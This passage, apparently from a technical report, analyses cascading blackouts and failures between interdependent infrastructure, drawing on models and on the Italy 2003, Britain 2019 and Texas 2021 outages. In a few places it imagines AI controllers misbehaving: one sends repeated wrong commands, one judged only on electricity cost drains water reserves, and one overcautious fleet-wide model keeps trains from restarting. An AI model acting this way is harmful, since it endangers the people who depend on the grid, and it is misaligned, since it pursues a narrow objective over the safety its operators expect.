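Two lines can carry 200 MW, so any total above that breaks the N-1 rule, even if no line is overloaded. Motter and Lai's α is 0.25 at 240 MW and about 0.58 at 190 MW, and three equal lines need at least 0.5 to withstand the loss of one. At 190 MW, the network can lose one line, but losing a second would put all 190 MW on the last one. After the first failure, operators must therefore reduce the total to 100 MW or restore the failed line before another fails.

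Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, model a cascade as a series of power-flow calculations. They remove a line at random, recalculate every flow, trip the line furthest above its emergency limit, and recalculate again. If the grid breaks into islands, they cut generation or demand in each one until the two match. The cascade ends when no line is overloaded.

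Small choices in this procedure can change the sizes of the blackouts it predicts. In the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) compare models that trip one overloaded line at a time with models that trip all of them at once. The first kind produces blackouts of every size, with larger ones increasingly rare, while the second tends to produce either small blackouts or huge ones. Both rules simplify how real lines fail. A line that is 20% overloaded heats up and sags, perhaps for many minutes, and may or may not touch a tree before someone reduces its load. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by giving each overloaded line a probability of tripping that depends on its load.

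The most common power-flow models also simplify the physics by leaving out voltage and reactive power and assuming that flows settle instantly after each failure. They are the best of the four for tracing overloads, but they cannot represent cascades that spread through changes in voltage.

### Counting failures

Branching models ignore the wires and simply count. Each failure causes λ further failures on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. One initial failure therefore leads on average to

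1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

failures in total, including itself. That comes to 2 failures at λ = 0.5 and 10 at λ = 0.9. Near λ = 1, small changes have large effects: a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. At λ = 1 or above, the average has no limit, and a cascade may continue until it runs out of grid.

The model does not show which line will fail next, and its average can obscure a line whose failure causes far more outages than the others. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, simulated cascades on a small test grid with nine lines. The failure of one line led to 3.78 further outages on average, and the failure of each of the others led to fewer than one. Branching models also usually treat failures as independent, but the two surviving lines in the 240 MW example trip for the same reason at nearly the same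 time.

### Why the next failure may be far away

Suppose 400 MW flows from north to south along two routes, a short western one and a long eastern one. The eastern route has three times the reactance, which is a line's opposition to changes in current, so it carries a third as much power, 100 MW compared with 300 MW on the western route. If a western line trips, the eastern route has to carry all 400 MW. If the weakest line there can carry only 250 MW, it is the next to fail, even if it is 500 kilometres away. A line next to the original fault that only feeds a local town carries the same power as before.

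Real cascades do jump like this. Hines and colleagues note that in the blackout of 2 July 1996 in the western United States, the sequence of failures jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. To measure how common such jumps are, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues grouped outages less than a minute apart into generations and compared 2,426 pairs of successive generations. In 23% of the pairs, the same line failed again after returning to service. In 17%, the next failure was on a neighbouring line, and in the remaining 60% it was further away. Half of the jumps covered more than 100 miles along the network, and an eighth covered more than 400.

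In the first minute, failures stay mostly local because protection relays respond to nearby faults. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, examined lines that failed within the same minute in the Pacific Northwest and New York. About 93% of the patterns they found involved a single line, and most of the others were small clusters of adjoining lines. Failures jump to distant lines later, as power shifts onto new routes.

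A controller that monitors only its own area may therefore handle the first minute well but respond badly to what follows. Suppose that separate AI systems control the western and eastern routes. After the western line trips, the western system detects one dead line and no overloads, so its readings indicate that the trouble is over. The eastern system detects that the flow on its lines has quadrupled, with no fault in its area. Reducing that flow requires cutting generation in the north and demand in the south, and the eastern system may control neither. Opening the overloaded line to protect it would complete the blackout.

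This is an inference from physics, not a record of anything an AI system has done. Relays have always had the same limitation, and so does a human operator who sees only one region. There is also no simple formula for how far away to look for overloads. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) found distant overloads even in a version of the Motter-Lai model, and *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) still calls a full mathematical account of such jumps an open challenge.

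Hines and colleagues offer a practical substitute, a map with arrows from each component to those that tend to fail after it. They simulated the loss of every possible pair of the 2,896 lines and transformers in a model of the Polish grid. Only 3,170 of the roughly 4.2 million pairs caused any further outage, and the researchers built the map from these. Cascades that look scattered on an ordinary map spread between neighbours on this one. A local controller could use such a map to identify which distant lines to watch, but the map would have to be rebuilt whenever the grid's flows changed substantially.

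### What outage records show about λ

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, estimated λ from 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They grouped the outages into stages by time and divided the number in each stage by the number in the stage before. They found that λ changes during a cascade, whereas Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, had assumed that it stays the same throughout.

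| Step in the cascade | Further outages per outage (λ) |
|---|---|
| From the initial outages to the first stage | 0.18 |
| From the first stage to the second | 0.38 |
| From the second stage to the third | 0.52 |
| From the third stage to the fourth | 0.68 |
| Later steps | About 0.75, with large scatter |
| Average over all outages | 0.29 |

With these values, a single line failure leads on average to about 0.4 more. If λ were 0.75 from the beginning, a single failure would lead on average to three more. Hines and colleagues attribute this kind of rise in λ to N-1 security, which makes a grid robust against the first loss but not against later ones. Similarly, the three parallel lines at 190 MW survive one loss but not two.

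That is probably not the whole explanation. The method counts an outage as the result of an earlier one if it came soon afterwards, so a storm that knocks down ten unrelated lines in an hour looks like a cascade. Storms also produce many of the long episodes, which pushes up λ in the later stages even if no line affects another. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) reports that, in the same 14 years of records, 3.7% of episodes during storms lasted ten generations or more, compared with 0.4% at other times. Lines that fail, return to service and fail again also add to the count. λ would therefore probably be lower than the table suggests if it included only failures that earlier failures caused. But storms cannot easily account for all of the rise, because long episodes were also more than twice as common at peak hours, when lines carry more power,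 as at other times.

Dobson and Carreras calculated that reducing λ in the early stages does more to prevent long cascades than reducing it later. An AI controller's error would therefore do the most harm in the minutes after the first failure.

### How large blackouts get

Many researchers have found that blackout sizes have a heavy tail, which means that very large blackouts, though rare, are far more common than a bell curve would predict. The usual candidate is a power law, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size x is roughly

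P(size > x) ≈ c × x⁻ᵃ

for large x, where c and a are constants. Nesti and colleagues examined 1,341 US blackouts between 2002 and 2018 and estimated a at 1.31 for the 448 that affected more than about 140,000 customers. At that value, a blackout ten times as large is about one-twentieth as likely.

Whether large blackouts do more total harm than medium ones depends on this exponent. If harm is proportional to the number of customers affected, then at a = 1.31 each tenfold increase in size roughly halves the total harm from blackouts in that size range. At a = 1, blackouts in every size range do equal total harm, and below 1 the largest do the most. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* puts a at 1 for North American blackouts measured by power lost. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, found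 that large blackouts carried more risk than medium ones in the western grid. These estimates use different measures of size, so they do not directly contradict one another, but they do not show that large blackouts always do the most harm.

Rosas-Casals and Solé (2009), in *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid*, doubted that the power law was well established. They wrote that most earlier studies had used poor statistics and that their results could not be trusted. Of 690 European incidents with a recorded loss of energy, only 104 were large enough to fall on the power law, and they judged the support for it "moderate". They ruled out a lognormal curve, which also allows for very large events but eventually falls off faster. However, their test gave p-values of about 0.7, so it could not distinguish the lognormal from the power law. The later American data have more events in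 the tail. The tail seems to be heavy, but its exact shape remains uncertain, especially beyond the largest blackout on record.

Researchers also dispute the cause. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, by Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), compared 15 years of North American blackouts with a computer model of a sandpile, in which added grains keep the slope on the verge of an avalanche. On this view, growing demand uses up a grid's spare capacity until blackouts prompt new investment, so the grid stays near its limit. Nesti and colleagues object that this resemblance does not show how blackouts become large. They propose a simpler cause, the enormous variation in city size. When a grid splits, they argue, the largest city on the side that is short of power mostly determines how many people lose supply. Their exponent for US city sizes, 1.37, is close to the one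 for blackouts.

Simulations of the German grid by Nesti and colleagues support part of this account. At moderate loading, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one separation of the grid, and even at high loading fewer than 4% involved four or more. A big blackout may therefore not need a long chain of failures, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on interrupting one. But the simulations did not reproduce a power law, which the team attributes to the network having fewer than 600 nodes.

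A heavy tail does not prove that failures cascaded. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) and *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) both find heavy tails in local distribution networks, where a severe storm can break hundreds of lines without any of them overloading another.

Heavy tails also make it hard to judge a new kind of controller by results. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) shows that the average cost of a large blackout is difficult to estimate accurately because a few extreme events dominate it. A utility that gave an AI system more authority and then went five years without a large blackout would have learned little about the system's effect on the largest blackouts. Changes in how far ordinary outages spread would show up sooner.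 Dobson estimates that about 1,000 episodes are enough to determine the probability of a long cascade to within a factor of 1.5, and the utility in that study had nearly 500 a year.

### Where a wrong command enters

The models of Motter and Lai, Nesti and colleagues, and Hines and colleagues all start with a failure and then trace how the network responds. None includes a controller that keeps making mistakes. But a wrong command can do more than start a cascade, and each kind of model can represent its other effects.

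| Model | Command as the first failure | Command as extra stress | Command repeated during the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | Disables a node | Lowers the thresholds of working nodes | Disables more nodes as their neighbours weaken |
| Motter-Lai | Disables a node | Raises loads, which uses up the margin α | Adds load after each round of failures |
| Power-flow | Opens a line or stops a generator | Changes generation or demand so that lines carry more | Changes them again while power is still rerouting |
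| Branching | Adds one initial failure | Raises λ | Adds new failures at every stage |

The three parallel lines show why the distinction matters. Suppose they carry 190 MW and a controller opens one by mistake. The other two hold because the grid was prepared to lose a line, whatever the cause. Now suppose the controller instead raises the total to 240 MW. Nothing trips, and the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, until an ordinary fault disconnects one line and the other two overload and trip. An investigator would probably find the fault before finding the command that raised the load.

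A repeated command can overload a grid that has already survived the first failure, even when each change is small enough to look harmless. If one line has failed and the other two carry 95 MW each, a controller trying to meet an output target might add 6 MW to the total every minute. Each line would then carry 98 MW after one minute and 101 MW after two, which is over the limit.

The same differences appear in the branching model. At λ = 0.5, one extra initial failure adds 2 failures on average. If extra stress raises λ to 0.9, the expected total from each initial failure rises to 10. If a controller instead trips one more line at every stage while λ stays at 0.5, the average number of failures per stage climbs from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and levels off near 2. A cascade that would normally die out then continues until someone stops the controller or no lines are left to trip.

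## How failures pass between coupled networks

When a substation loses power, the router beside it may shut down, and the operator may lose contact with other substations that relied on that router. The failure has passed from the power grid to the telecoms network and back. Watts's model and others that trace failures through a single network cannot represent this loop. In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and four colleagues published a model that can, and much of the later research on coupled infrastructure builds on it.

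In one model, two networks that each survive heavy damage alone can collapse together, suddenly and completely, after much less damage. Other models give the opposite result, and much of the disagreement is about what happens to equipment when it stops receiving commands.

### Damage that goes back and forth

The 2010 model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A has one randomly chosen partner in B, and neither partner can work without the other. A node must also belong to the largest connected part of its own network, its core. Anything cut off from the core counts as failed. The cascade then runs as follows, as Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, explain:

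1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and any others that this cuts off from A's core fail with them.
2. The partners of all these nodes fail in B.
3. Their loss breaks B into pieces, and every piece outside B's core fails too.
4. The partners of the newly failed B nodes fail in A, which cuts more of A off from its core.
5. The damage returns to B, and the process repeats until a round brings no new failures.

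Suppose the links within both networks are random and each node has k of them on average. If p is the share of A's nodes left after the first failures, and P is the share of each network still working at the end, then

P = p × (1 − exp(−kP))²

*Robustness of a Network of Networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) derives this as one case of a formula for any number of networks. The term exp(−kP) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the working core, so 1 − exp(−kP) is the chance that at least one does. The second chance is squared because the node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square.

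With four links per node, the two formulas give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

When up to 38% of nodes are removed, coupling makes the damage worse but not catastrophic. Removing one percentage point more destroys both networks. The same network on its own shrinks steadily and keeps a core until about 75% of its nodes are gone. In general, a single random network loses its core when p, the fraction of nodes remaining after the initial failure, falls to 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. A coupled pair loses its core when p falls to about 2.46/k. With more networks, collapse takes smaller losses. Three random networks that depend on one another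 collapse after losing about 23% of nodes, and five after losing less than 5%.

A tiny increase in the initial damage can bring on a total collapse, but the collapse may take many steps. If 39% of nodes fail at the start, A's core shrinks to 54% of the network, then B's to 45%, A's to 41% and B's to 39%. The shrinking then slows, and the cores take about 18 steps to go from 35% to 25%. They disappear about five steps later.

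*Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) explains the slow stretch of a cascade in terms of branching. Early on, each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average, because both networks are still well connected. As the networks lose connections, this number (λ in the branching models) rises to about one, and failures continue at a nearly constant rate. The cascade may stop by chance at this stage. If it doesn't, λ rises above one and the rest of the collapse happens quickly. An operator who saw failures level off in such a system could easily conclude that the worst was over. Because the model measures time in steps rather than minutes, it can't show how long an operator would have to act.

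### How literally to take the model

One of the formula's predictions is plainly wrong for real grids. According to the formula, two fully coupled random networks with fewer than about 2.46 links per node collapse after even the smallest failure. The model of the Polish grid that Korkali and colleagues used has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, or 2.42 links per node, counting each link at both ends. A grid like this and its communication network should therefore disintegrate the first time a component fails, yet real grids routinely lose components without collapsing. Power grids are not random networks, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them, but the result still suggests that the model's assumptions are too severe.

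Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017), in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*, identify two weaknesses in Gao and colleagues' model. It does not distinguish between types of node within a network, such as power stations and substations, or phone masts and routers. It also assumes that a connected core works, although the power stations left in it may not produce enough for everything connected to them. That assumption makes the model underestimate failures. Its rule that every piece outside the core fails makes it overestimate them, because a cut-off piece of a real grid may contain its own power station and keep running. Gao and colleagues offered the model as a simple benchmark for checking detailed simulations.

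The layout of the networks also matters. *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks* (2011) found coupled networks far more robust when every node has the same number of links than when the number varies. The gain is small with two networks and four links per node, where the paper's formula predicts collapse after 41% of nodes are removed instead of 39%. With five networks, the predicted collapse comes at about 29% instead of less than 5%.

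A network with a few highly connected hubs can, on its own, keep a connected core through almost any amount of random failure, because a random failure seldom hits a hub. Coupling it to another network weakens this protection, because a hub may then depend on a partner node with only one or two links, and it fails when that partner does.

### When only some nodes need a partner

Many real nodes can manage without a partner for a while. Havlin and colleagues give the example of a server with an emergency power supply. *Interdependent networks* (2010) extended the model to cases where only some nodes depend on the other network, and found that weaker coupling turns the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. For two random networks with four links per node, the calculation gives these results:

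| Share of nodes in each network that need a partner | First failures in A that destroy its core | How the core disappears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Gradually |
| 50% | 72% | Gradually |
| 80% | 51% | Suddenly |
| All | 39% | Suddenly |

Making half the nodes independent therefore restores nearly all the robustness lost to coupling, but this may not hold for real infrastructure. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) repeated the analysis with square lattices, in which each node connects only to its nearest neighbours. The lattices collapsed suddenly at any level of coupling above zero. A single lattice kept its core until about 41% of nodes were removed, while a fully coupled pair lost its core at about 17%.

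Geography constrains infrastructure, and few power lines directly join distant points, so a lattice resembles a power grid in some ways more than a random network does. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, the Polish grid was only slightly more robust than a lattice. If that comparison holds, even a few dependencies could make a collapse sudden, although having fewer would still be better.

### Links that share load

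Links between networks can also relieve stress. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* using a sandpile model, a type of model that Carreras and colleagues had compared with blackouts. Grains of load land on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. The researchers ran the model on two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own network, and they varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network.

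The chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network was lowest when about 7.5% of nodes had an outside link, give or take one percentage point. The chance was then about 70% lower than when the two networks were almost isolated. A few links let an overloaded network pass load to its neighbour, which usually absorbs it. With more links, load comes back more often, and the neighbour's own cascades spread across more easily.

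But small cascades, of up to about 50 nodes, became more common with every added link. The largest cascades across the two networks combined also grew, mainly because each new link added capacity and therefore more load that could topple. When the researchers moved existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest combined cascades hardly grew. The best share also differed between unequal networks, at about 5% for a network with three links per node and 30% for the other, which had four.

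The model was also run on two real grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and are connected by 8 lines. In one of these grids, the largest cascades shrank as the number of connecting lines rose from 0 to 8 to 16.

This is compatible with the result from Buldyrev and colleagues, because the links in the two models represent different things. In the sandpile model, a link carries load, as a power line between two grids does, and no node needs a partner to work. The 7.5% therefore doesn't indicate how many substations should depend on a telecoms network. It also comes from an abstract model in which load moves in equal grains and does not follow the laws that govern electricity.

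### Three ways to connect a grid to its controls

Korkali and colleagues challenged the 2010 model more directly. They used a power-flow model to trace overloads on the Polish grid, and added a communication network that served a useful function. To build that network, they copied the grid's layout and randomly rewired 10% of the links. They then varied the share of grid nodes connected to it from none to all.

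A control centre sat at the most central point of the communication network. After each simulated minute, it collected measurements from every grid node it could reach. It then calculated the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve overloaded lines, and sent commands to make them. The researchers compared three designs.

| Design | When a communication node fails | What its failure does to the grid |
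|---|---|---|
| "Ideal" | Never, because it has reliable backup power | Nothing |
| "Non-ideal" | With a probability equal to the share of local demand disconnected | The control centre loses contact with that location and any others it can no longer reach |
| "Vulnerable" | As in the non-ideal design | As in the non-ideal design, and generation and demand there also shut down at once |

In each simulation, 5% of the nodes failed at random. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand at the end. In the ideal and non-ideal designs, the grid became steadily more robust as coupling increased, and it did best when every node had a connection. Coupling hurt only in the vulnerable design, and the harm was slight when the researchers instead measured the average share of demand served. They call this design extreme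 and unrealistic because engineers try to prevent this kind of dependence.

In a version of the 2010 model run on the same grid for comparison, more coupling always made the grid weaker. On four other network layouts, including a lattice and a random network, full coupling also helped in the non-ideal design and hurt in the 2010 model. None of the results showed an intermediate optimum like the one Brummitt and colleagues found.

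The results disagree mainly because links in the 2010 model only transmit failures, so removing one is always an improvement. In the Polish simulations, a link also lets the control centre stop a cascade, and this benefit outweighed the risk that the link would fail. A second reason is that a power station that loses contact fails in the 2010 model but keeps generating in the non-ideal design. The vulnerable design gives the control centre useful control but also makes stations fail when they lose contact, and the harm from those failures outweighed the benefit of control.

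The favourable result assumes that the control centre always makes the best choice its measurements allow, and that overloaded lines trip slowly enough for a controller that acts once a minute to intervene before they do. The power-flow model also leaves out voltage collapse. Some real cascades finish in seconds, too fast for such a controller to stop, however closely it is coupled to the grid.

### Did communication failures cause Italy's blackout?

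The standard real-world example for the 2010 model is the blackout that hit almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power grid and the communication network. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes a small power failure that cascaded between the two networks. As late as 2020, Valdez and colleagues wrote that failures in communication and transport networks had in turn accelerated the grid's failure.

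UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gave a different account in its official investigation, published as the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

At 03:01, a heavily loaded line in Switzerland arced to a tree and disconnected. Its power shifted to other lines, raising the load on another Swiss line to about 110% of capacity, a level it could safely carry for about 15 minutes. Operators tried to reconnect the first line, but an automatic device blocked the attempt because the voltages at the line's two ends were too far out of step.

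At 03:11, the Swiss coordination centre telephoned the Italian control room in Rome and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW. The control room did so within ten minutes, but the reduction was too small. At 03:25 the second line, probably sagging from the heat, also arced to a tree. Within twelve seconds, the remaining lines into Italy had tripped, leaving the country about 6,600 MW short of power. Automatic load shedding slowed the fall in frequency, but power stations kept disconnecting, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after it was cut off.

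UCTE names four root causes:

- the failure to reconnect the first line
- the operators' lack of urgency about the second, and a request to Italy that was too small
- the unstable conditions and collapsing voltage in Italy as it separated
- possibly, poor tree cutting.

UCTE does not list a failed communication network among the causes of the 2003 Italian blackout. Its table of reasons why 62 large generating units tripped includes low frequency, low voltage and overheated exhaust gas, but not lost communications. One of the lesser causes was low gas pressure in an industrial pipeline, so there was at least one sign of coupling between networks, though not the kind in the model. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) also attributes the collapse to a loss of imports that load shedding failed to make up for.

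Telecoms failed later, while crews were already restoring the grid. From 06:31, three hours after the collapse, an outage at a telecoms company left the control centre in Rome without data from the areas around Florence and north of Rome. Naples and Palermo followed at 08:50. UCTE judged that the first outage had little effect on how long restoration took, but that the later ones complicated the work. This evidence supports half of the loop, since the blackout probably contributed to the loss of telecoms, which hampered the recovery, but nothing in UCTE's account shows telecoms failures bringing down the grid.

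The misunderstanding may come partly from a map of Italy that Havlin and colleagues reproduce. On it, one power station fails, four communication servers lose power, three more lose their connection, and further stations then shut down. The map uses real locations to illustrate the model, but the cascade is simulated, with each server assigned to its nearest power station. It does not reconstruct what happened that night.

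Other models built on Italian networks give mixed results. Banerjee and colleagues describe one by Rosato and colleagues, which linked the country's high-voltage grid to its universities' internet backbone. An internet node worked as long as the nearest supply point received at least 75% of its normal power. A few failed power lines could disconnect the whole backbone, but the dependence ran only one way, so failures in the backbone could not affect the grid. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, despite its account of the 2003 blackout, found the Italian network robust against total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable.

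### Lost commands and wrong ones

In all these dependency models, a node either works or fails, and a link either carries messages or does not. The models therefore cover the loss of control when communications stop, but they leave out wrong commands, which can arise while every node and link is working.

In the Italian blackout, the crucial communication error was closer to a wrong command than to a lost one. The telephone worked and Rome carried out the Swiss operators' request, but the request was inadequate. Italy was using about 3,500 MW at the time to pump water into storage reservoirs. Under their own checklist, the Swiss operators should have asked Rome to stop the pumps, which Rome could have done in about five minutes, and UCTE concluded that this would have been enough. The Swiss centre later maintained that it had reported the lost line and the overload, while Rome maintained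 that it had heard only the request for 300 MW.

Coupling affects the two kinds of error differently. None of the models tests this, so the comparison below is inferred from how they work.

| | Loss of control | Wrong command |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of connecting more equipment | Gives the controller more ways to help, but more equipment may lose contact | Extends the reach of the error |
| Effect of backup power for communications | Keeps useful commands flowing | Keeps harmful commands flowing |
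| What an operator sees | Missing data and link alarms | Healthy links and completed commands |

A safe default, which separates the non-ideal design from the vulnerable one, would not help against a wrong command. Equipment falls back to its default when commands stop, but in this case the controller is still sending them.

Of the models described here, the Polish simulation comes closest to including wrong commands. When the control centre loses contact with part of the grid, it leaves the lines it can no longer measure out of its calculation, so it could relieve an overload on a measured line by pushing more power onto an unmeasured one. Coupling still helped despite this flaw. But the control centre could only reduce generation and demand, and its calculation had no other errors. An AI controller with a bad objective or a frozen sensor would have other errors, and it could also raise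 generation or demand unless its designers prevented it.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the error rate could matter. Suppose a correct round of commands prevents an average loss of b, a wrong round causes an average loss of h, and a share w of all rounds is wrong. Connecting the controller then pays on average only if

w < b / (b + h)

If a wrong round does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the controller must be wrong in fewer than about 5% of rounds to do more good than harm on average. If the harm is 1,000 times as large, the limit is about 0.1%. Even a controller that meets the limit may not be worth using, because one wrong round could affect every connected site at once, as with the fleet of batteries that share a fault.

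Researchers could measure b and h by rerunning the Polish simulation with a control centre that sometimes reads a false flow or sends a cut to the wrong place. If the harm from these errors grew faster with coupling than the benefit did, the best level of coupling would be below 100%, even in the ideal design, where communications never fail.

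## What real outages show about links between sectors

The dependency models measure a cascade in steps. In a real outage, a failure can take a tenth of a second or two days to spread from one network to another, and people can interrupt that step only during the delay. The length of the delay depends mostly on the second network's buffer, which is whatever it has stored, such as charge in batteries, water in towers, gas in pipes or diesel beside a generator.

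### How long buffers last

A buffer runs out after

time = amount stored / (rate of use − rate of supply)

Suppose a town uses 200 cubic metres of water an hour and its tower holds 3,000. If a power cut stops the pumps, a full tower empties in 15 hours. If half the supply continues, it lasts 30 hours. If the tower was only a third full at the start and all the pumps stop, it lasts 5 hours. An AI controller could cause that low level long before any power cut by letting the tower drain whenever electricity is expensive. This is an inference, but water companies already time their pumping to save money, and a controller judged only on the electricity bill would tend to keep the water level low.

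| Link | What stops without a buffer | Usual buffer | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity to telecoms | Masts and exchanges, at once | Batteries, plus generators at large sites | A few hours at a mast, days at a large exchange |
| Electricity to water | Pumps at once, pressure within minutes | Towers and tanks, some generators | Half a day to a day |
| Electricity to rail | Electric trains, at once | Batteries for lights and radio, usually none for moving the train | An hour or two |
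| Electricity to hospitals | Lights and equipment, at once | Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes on batteries, then a day or more |
| Gas to electricity | Gas-fired power stations, as pressure falls | Gas already in the pipes, spare oil at some plants | Hours |
| Electricity to gas | Electric pumps, compressors and processing plants, at once | Gas already in the pipes, generators at some sites | Hours |
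| Electricity to data centres | Computers, within about 20 milliseconds | Batteries or flywheels, then diesel generators | Seconds to minutes, then a day or two |

These are rough engineering figures, and sites vary widely. The telecoms failures that hampered Italy's recovery in 2003 began three hours after the grid collapsed, about when the first batteries would be expected to run out. Buffers also have to switch on when the power fails, and some in Britain did not in 2019.

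### Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire, and protection relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. According to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), an offshore wind farm, part of a gas-fired power station and many small generators cut their output by more than 1,130 MW in total within about a second. The falling frequency then disconnected more small generators. Losses reached about 2,000 MW, but the grid operator had reserves for only 1,000 MW.

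When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, relays cut off 1.15 million customers, who made up 892 MW of demand. Net demand on the grid fell by only about 350 MW, apparently because about 550 MW of small generators went offline at the same time. The frequency returned to normal within five minutes, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

The railways took much longer to recover, although most trains never lost their electricity supply. The frequency stayed below 49 hertz for about 33 seconds. Within the first 200 milliseconds, 29 trains shut themselves down, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). There was a good reason for them to stop, because their power converters can interfere with signalling circuits when the supply frequency is abnormal, but they had no need to stay stopped once the frequency recovered.

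The trains' software determined whether a driver could restart them. Siemens, which built the trains, was partway through an update. On trains with the older version, the driver could clear the shutdown by resetting the battery. Siemens had worried that drivers who did this after a dangerous fault might unknowingly restore power to damaged equipment. The newer version therefore required a technician to connect a laptop to the train after certain shutdowns, including those caused by low supply frequency. Drivers restarted 7 of the 29 trains. The other 22 had to wait for a technician, and only 18 technicians were available at first.

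The stranded trains blocked busy lines into London. Train companies cancelled 371 services and cut short 220 more. Bialek (2019), a power engineer, reported an earlier count of sixty trains and said drivers restarted half of them within ten minutes. The regulator's lower figure is probably more accurate because it followed discussions with both Siemens and the train operator.

In engineering, a latch is a protective action that starts automatically but needs a person to undo it. A buffer can absorb a short disturbance, but this latch turned a 33-second disturbance into disruption that lasted until the next day. The regulator points out that most faults that cause permanent lock-outs affect a single train and are unlikely to occur on many at once. Low frequency, however, affects every train on the grid. The result was a common-mode failure, and testing one train at a time would not have revealed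 its scale.

The trains followed fixed thresholds that Siemens had programmed, so no AI controller made this decision. But an AI system that diagnosed faults could also have to decide whether a train was safe to restart. Inferring from the software the trains had in 2019, if a whole fleet shared one overcautious model, all the trains might fail to restart at the same time.

Buffers worked better elsewhere. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), a partnership of government, regulator and industry, reviewed the outage's effects in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020). Four hospitals lost their mains supply, and all switched to backup power automatically. At one water company, booster pumps failed to switch over, which lowered the pressure for 3,000 customers, but only about 180 still had a problem within half an hour. An oil refinery shut down safely when its protection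 system detected the falling frequency, but took several weeks to resume full operation.

E3C's list of affected services includes no telecoms failures. That fits with batteries outlasting a 45-minute power cut, but a missing entry is weak evidence.

The damage in Britain seems to have spread from the grid to the railway and the refinery, but not back. Stopped trains and an idle refinery draw less electricity, which helps a grid that is short of power.

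### Gas and electricity in Texas, February 2021

Texas burns gas to make much of its electricity, and uses electricity to produce and process gas. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled parts of both systems. The main official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). FERC regulates interstate trade in power and gas in the United States, and NERC writes the reliability standards for the grid.

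Gas wells began to freeze or shut down around 7 February. By the 17th, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had fallen by more than half from its January average, and FERC puts the fall in Texas alone at 70.1%. Many gas-fired power stations relied on contracts that did not guarantee them gas or pipeline space, so they were at a disadvantage in competing for gas with homes that needed heating.

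Early on 15 February, power stations were failing faster than ERCOT could replace their output. Its operators ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding at 1:20 a.m., but the frequency continued to fall. At one point they had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting, a loss that could have blacked out the entire grid. By 7 p.m. they had ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, and some load shedding continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power. At least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

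The load shedding saved the grid but also cut power to gas facilities. Utilities tried to protect critical customers such as hospitals, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the protected lists. Without power, those facilities supplied less gas to power stations, which then generated less electricity. ERCOT, which decides how much load to shed but leaves the choice of circuits to the utilities, had not foreseen this effect.

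The loop was real, but it was not the main cause of the disaster. FERC attributes 43.3% of the fall in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5% to power losses at gas facilities. The second figure combines load shedding with power lines that the storm brought down. Gas supply problems, in turn, caused 27.3% of the failures at power stations across the region. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of the size of the loop:

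0.215 × 0.273 ≈ 0.06

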